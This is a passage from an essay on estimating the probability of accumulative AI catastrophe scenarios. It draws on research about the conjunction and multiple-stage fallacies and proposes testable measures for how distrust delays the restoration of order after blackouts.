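In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, although the second group's scenario could not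 happen without the first group's.

The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by giving it a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that this high estimate raises their estimate of both happening. The perfect storm could have the same effect. Someone who thinks a worldwide collapse by 2040 is almost impossible may find it more likely once a blackout, a crash and riots lead up to it. Yet each added event can only lower the probability of the whole story.

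Some psychologists later argued that wording explains part of the effect, because people can take "probable" to mean plausible. But Tversky and Kahneman also found the effect in a betting game that didn't use the word. With $25 at stake, 65 per cent of players bet on a sequence of die rolls instead of a shorter one that was more likely to come up because the longer one contained it. Whatever the reason, a reader who takes a plausible scenario for a probable one has been misled.

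People are less likely to judge a part larger than the whole when they estimate counts instead of percentages. When students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group, which is part of the first. Only 25 per cent did so when they estimated how many men out of 100 belonged to each group. A survey about the perfect storm could likewise ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures a blackout hits three continents, and in how many of those a world war follows.

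Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, which is roughly what Kasirzadeh and Bales want from theirs. But Tversky and Kahneman object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

### Too many steps, or too many routes

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and split an outcome into so many steps that it looks impossible. Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 per cent chance, or about 2 per cent for all six, but Trump won the nomination.

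Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps often forget how much the success of early steps should change their estimates for later ones. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid very high probabilities for fear of seeming overconfident. Someone who never gives a step more than 80 per cent can give a ten-step scenario at most an 11 per cent chance, and a twenty-step scenario about 1 per cent, whatever the scenario describes.

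Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is not itself a fallacy, as several commenters on the post pointed out. The calculation is exact if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. One commenter, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters did this all the time.

The practical difficulty is deciding how finely to split a scenario into steps. Murray and colleagues find that narrow steps are easier to estimate and show more clearly where a safeguard would help. But experts estimating narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, so their combined answers may not describe a coherent course of events. Murray and colleagues generally stop splitting once an expert can estimate each step, which seems a sensible rule for the perfect storm too.

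Defenders of the accumulative hypothesis risk a different error, because they can point to many possible routes to collapse. An EA Forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, warns that slightly overestimating the chance of each route can make almost any outcome look likely. If twenty separate routes each had a 0.1 per cent chance, the total would be about 2 per cent. If someone guessed 1 per cent for each, which sounds just as modest, the total would be nearly 20 per cent.

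### What a testable link needs

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends replacing the question of whether AI will cause human extinction with narrower ones, such as how often people restore essential services after a particular kind of disruption. Each question needs an observation period and a definition of success. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction with a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than one with "tenfold".

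Someone should therefore state each link's direction, size and delay, the conditions under which it holds, and a sign that observers could look for. The link from distrust to disorder is a good test case because step 4 depends on it. Kasirzadeh writes that divisive narratives "impede efforts to restore stability and order". The quotation gives a direction, but "impede" could mean anything from an hour's delay to permanent failure.

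A testable version needs definitions first. *Trust* could be the share of adults who say, in a survey before any blackout, that they would follow official emergency instructions. *Order* could count as restored once shop break-ins and assault injuries have stayed within 20 per cent of their usual level for three days. Insurance and hospital records would be better evidence than emergency calls, since phones may not work. The link might then look like this, with invented figures:

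| What to state | The link from distrust to failed restoration of order |
|---|---|
| Direction | Lower trust before a blackout makes order return more slowly |
| Size | Each 10-point fall in trust makes the return of order take 10 per cent longer |
| Delay | The effect begins around the third day, as food and water run low |
| Conditions | Officials need the public's cooperation, and places are alike in poverty, damage, policing and length of blackout |
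| Observable sign | More people ignore curfews and rationing, and more relief crews turn back |

Even a rough estimate of how much a loss of trust delays the return of order would be very informative. Suppose order normally returns after five days, and trust falls by 40 points. If every 10 points lost made the delay 10 per cent longer, order would return after about seven days, which is unpleasant but far from collapse. For the disorder to last six months, every 10 points lost would have to make the delay almost two and a half times as long. In either case, if AI had caused only 10 of the 40 points, it would be responsible for only part of the delay.

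Researchers could measure how long distrust delays the return of order without waiting for a cyberattack, because hurricanes and ice storms also cause long local blackouts. They could survey trust in storm-prone districts beforehand, then compare how quickly order returned. The earlier evidence from New York's looting and from Covid is related, but it doesn't measure this delay.

The survey has to come before the relief effort because a badly run effort also destroys trust. Even then, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* warns that one event following another doesn't prove the first caused the second. A distrustful district, for example, may wait longer for repairs because it is also poor. The paper adds that averages can hide a badly affected group, but searching for such groups can produce unreliable findings. A single hostile neighbourhood might block a relief convoy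 in an otherwise trusting city, so researchers should decide before the storm which neighbourhoods to examine.

They should also decide in advance what would count as evidence against the link. Suppose they followed 200 districts through blackouts of a week or more, and order took less than 10 per cent longer to return where trust was 40 points lower. If the data were precise enough to rule out a doubling of the recovery time, this would be strong evidence against step 4. If distrustful districts took 50 per cent longer but all recovered, distrust would look like a risk factor rather than a cause of lasting breakdown. A small study that found no difference would mean little, because it could easily miss a large effect.

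Kasirzadeh could fairly object that districts hit by a storm get help from outside, which would be scarce after a blackout on three continents. But if the harms compound, distrust should do more damage where help arrives late. Researchers could test this by comparing districts that got help on the second day with districts that got it on the tenth. If distrust delayed the return of order by one day in both groups, the harms would only add up. If it delayed the return of order by one day in the first group and ten in the second, that would be direct evidence of compounding.
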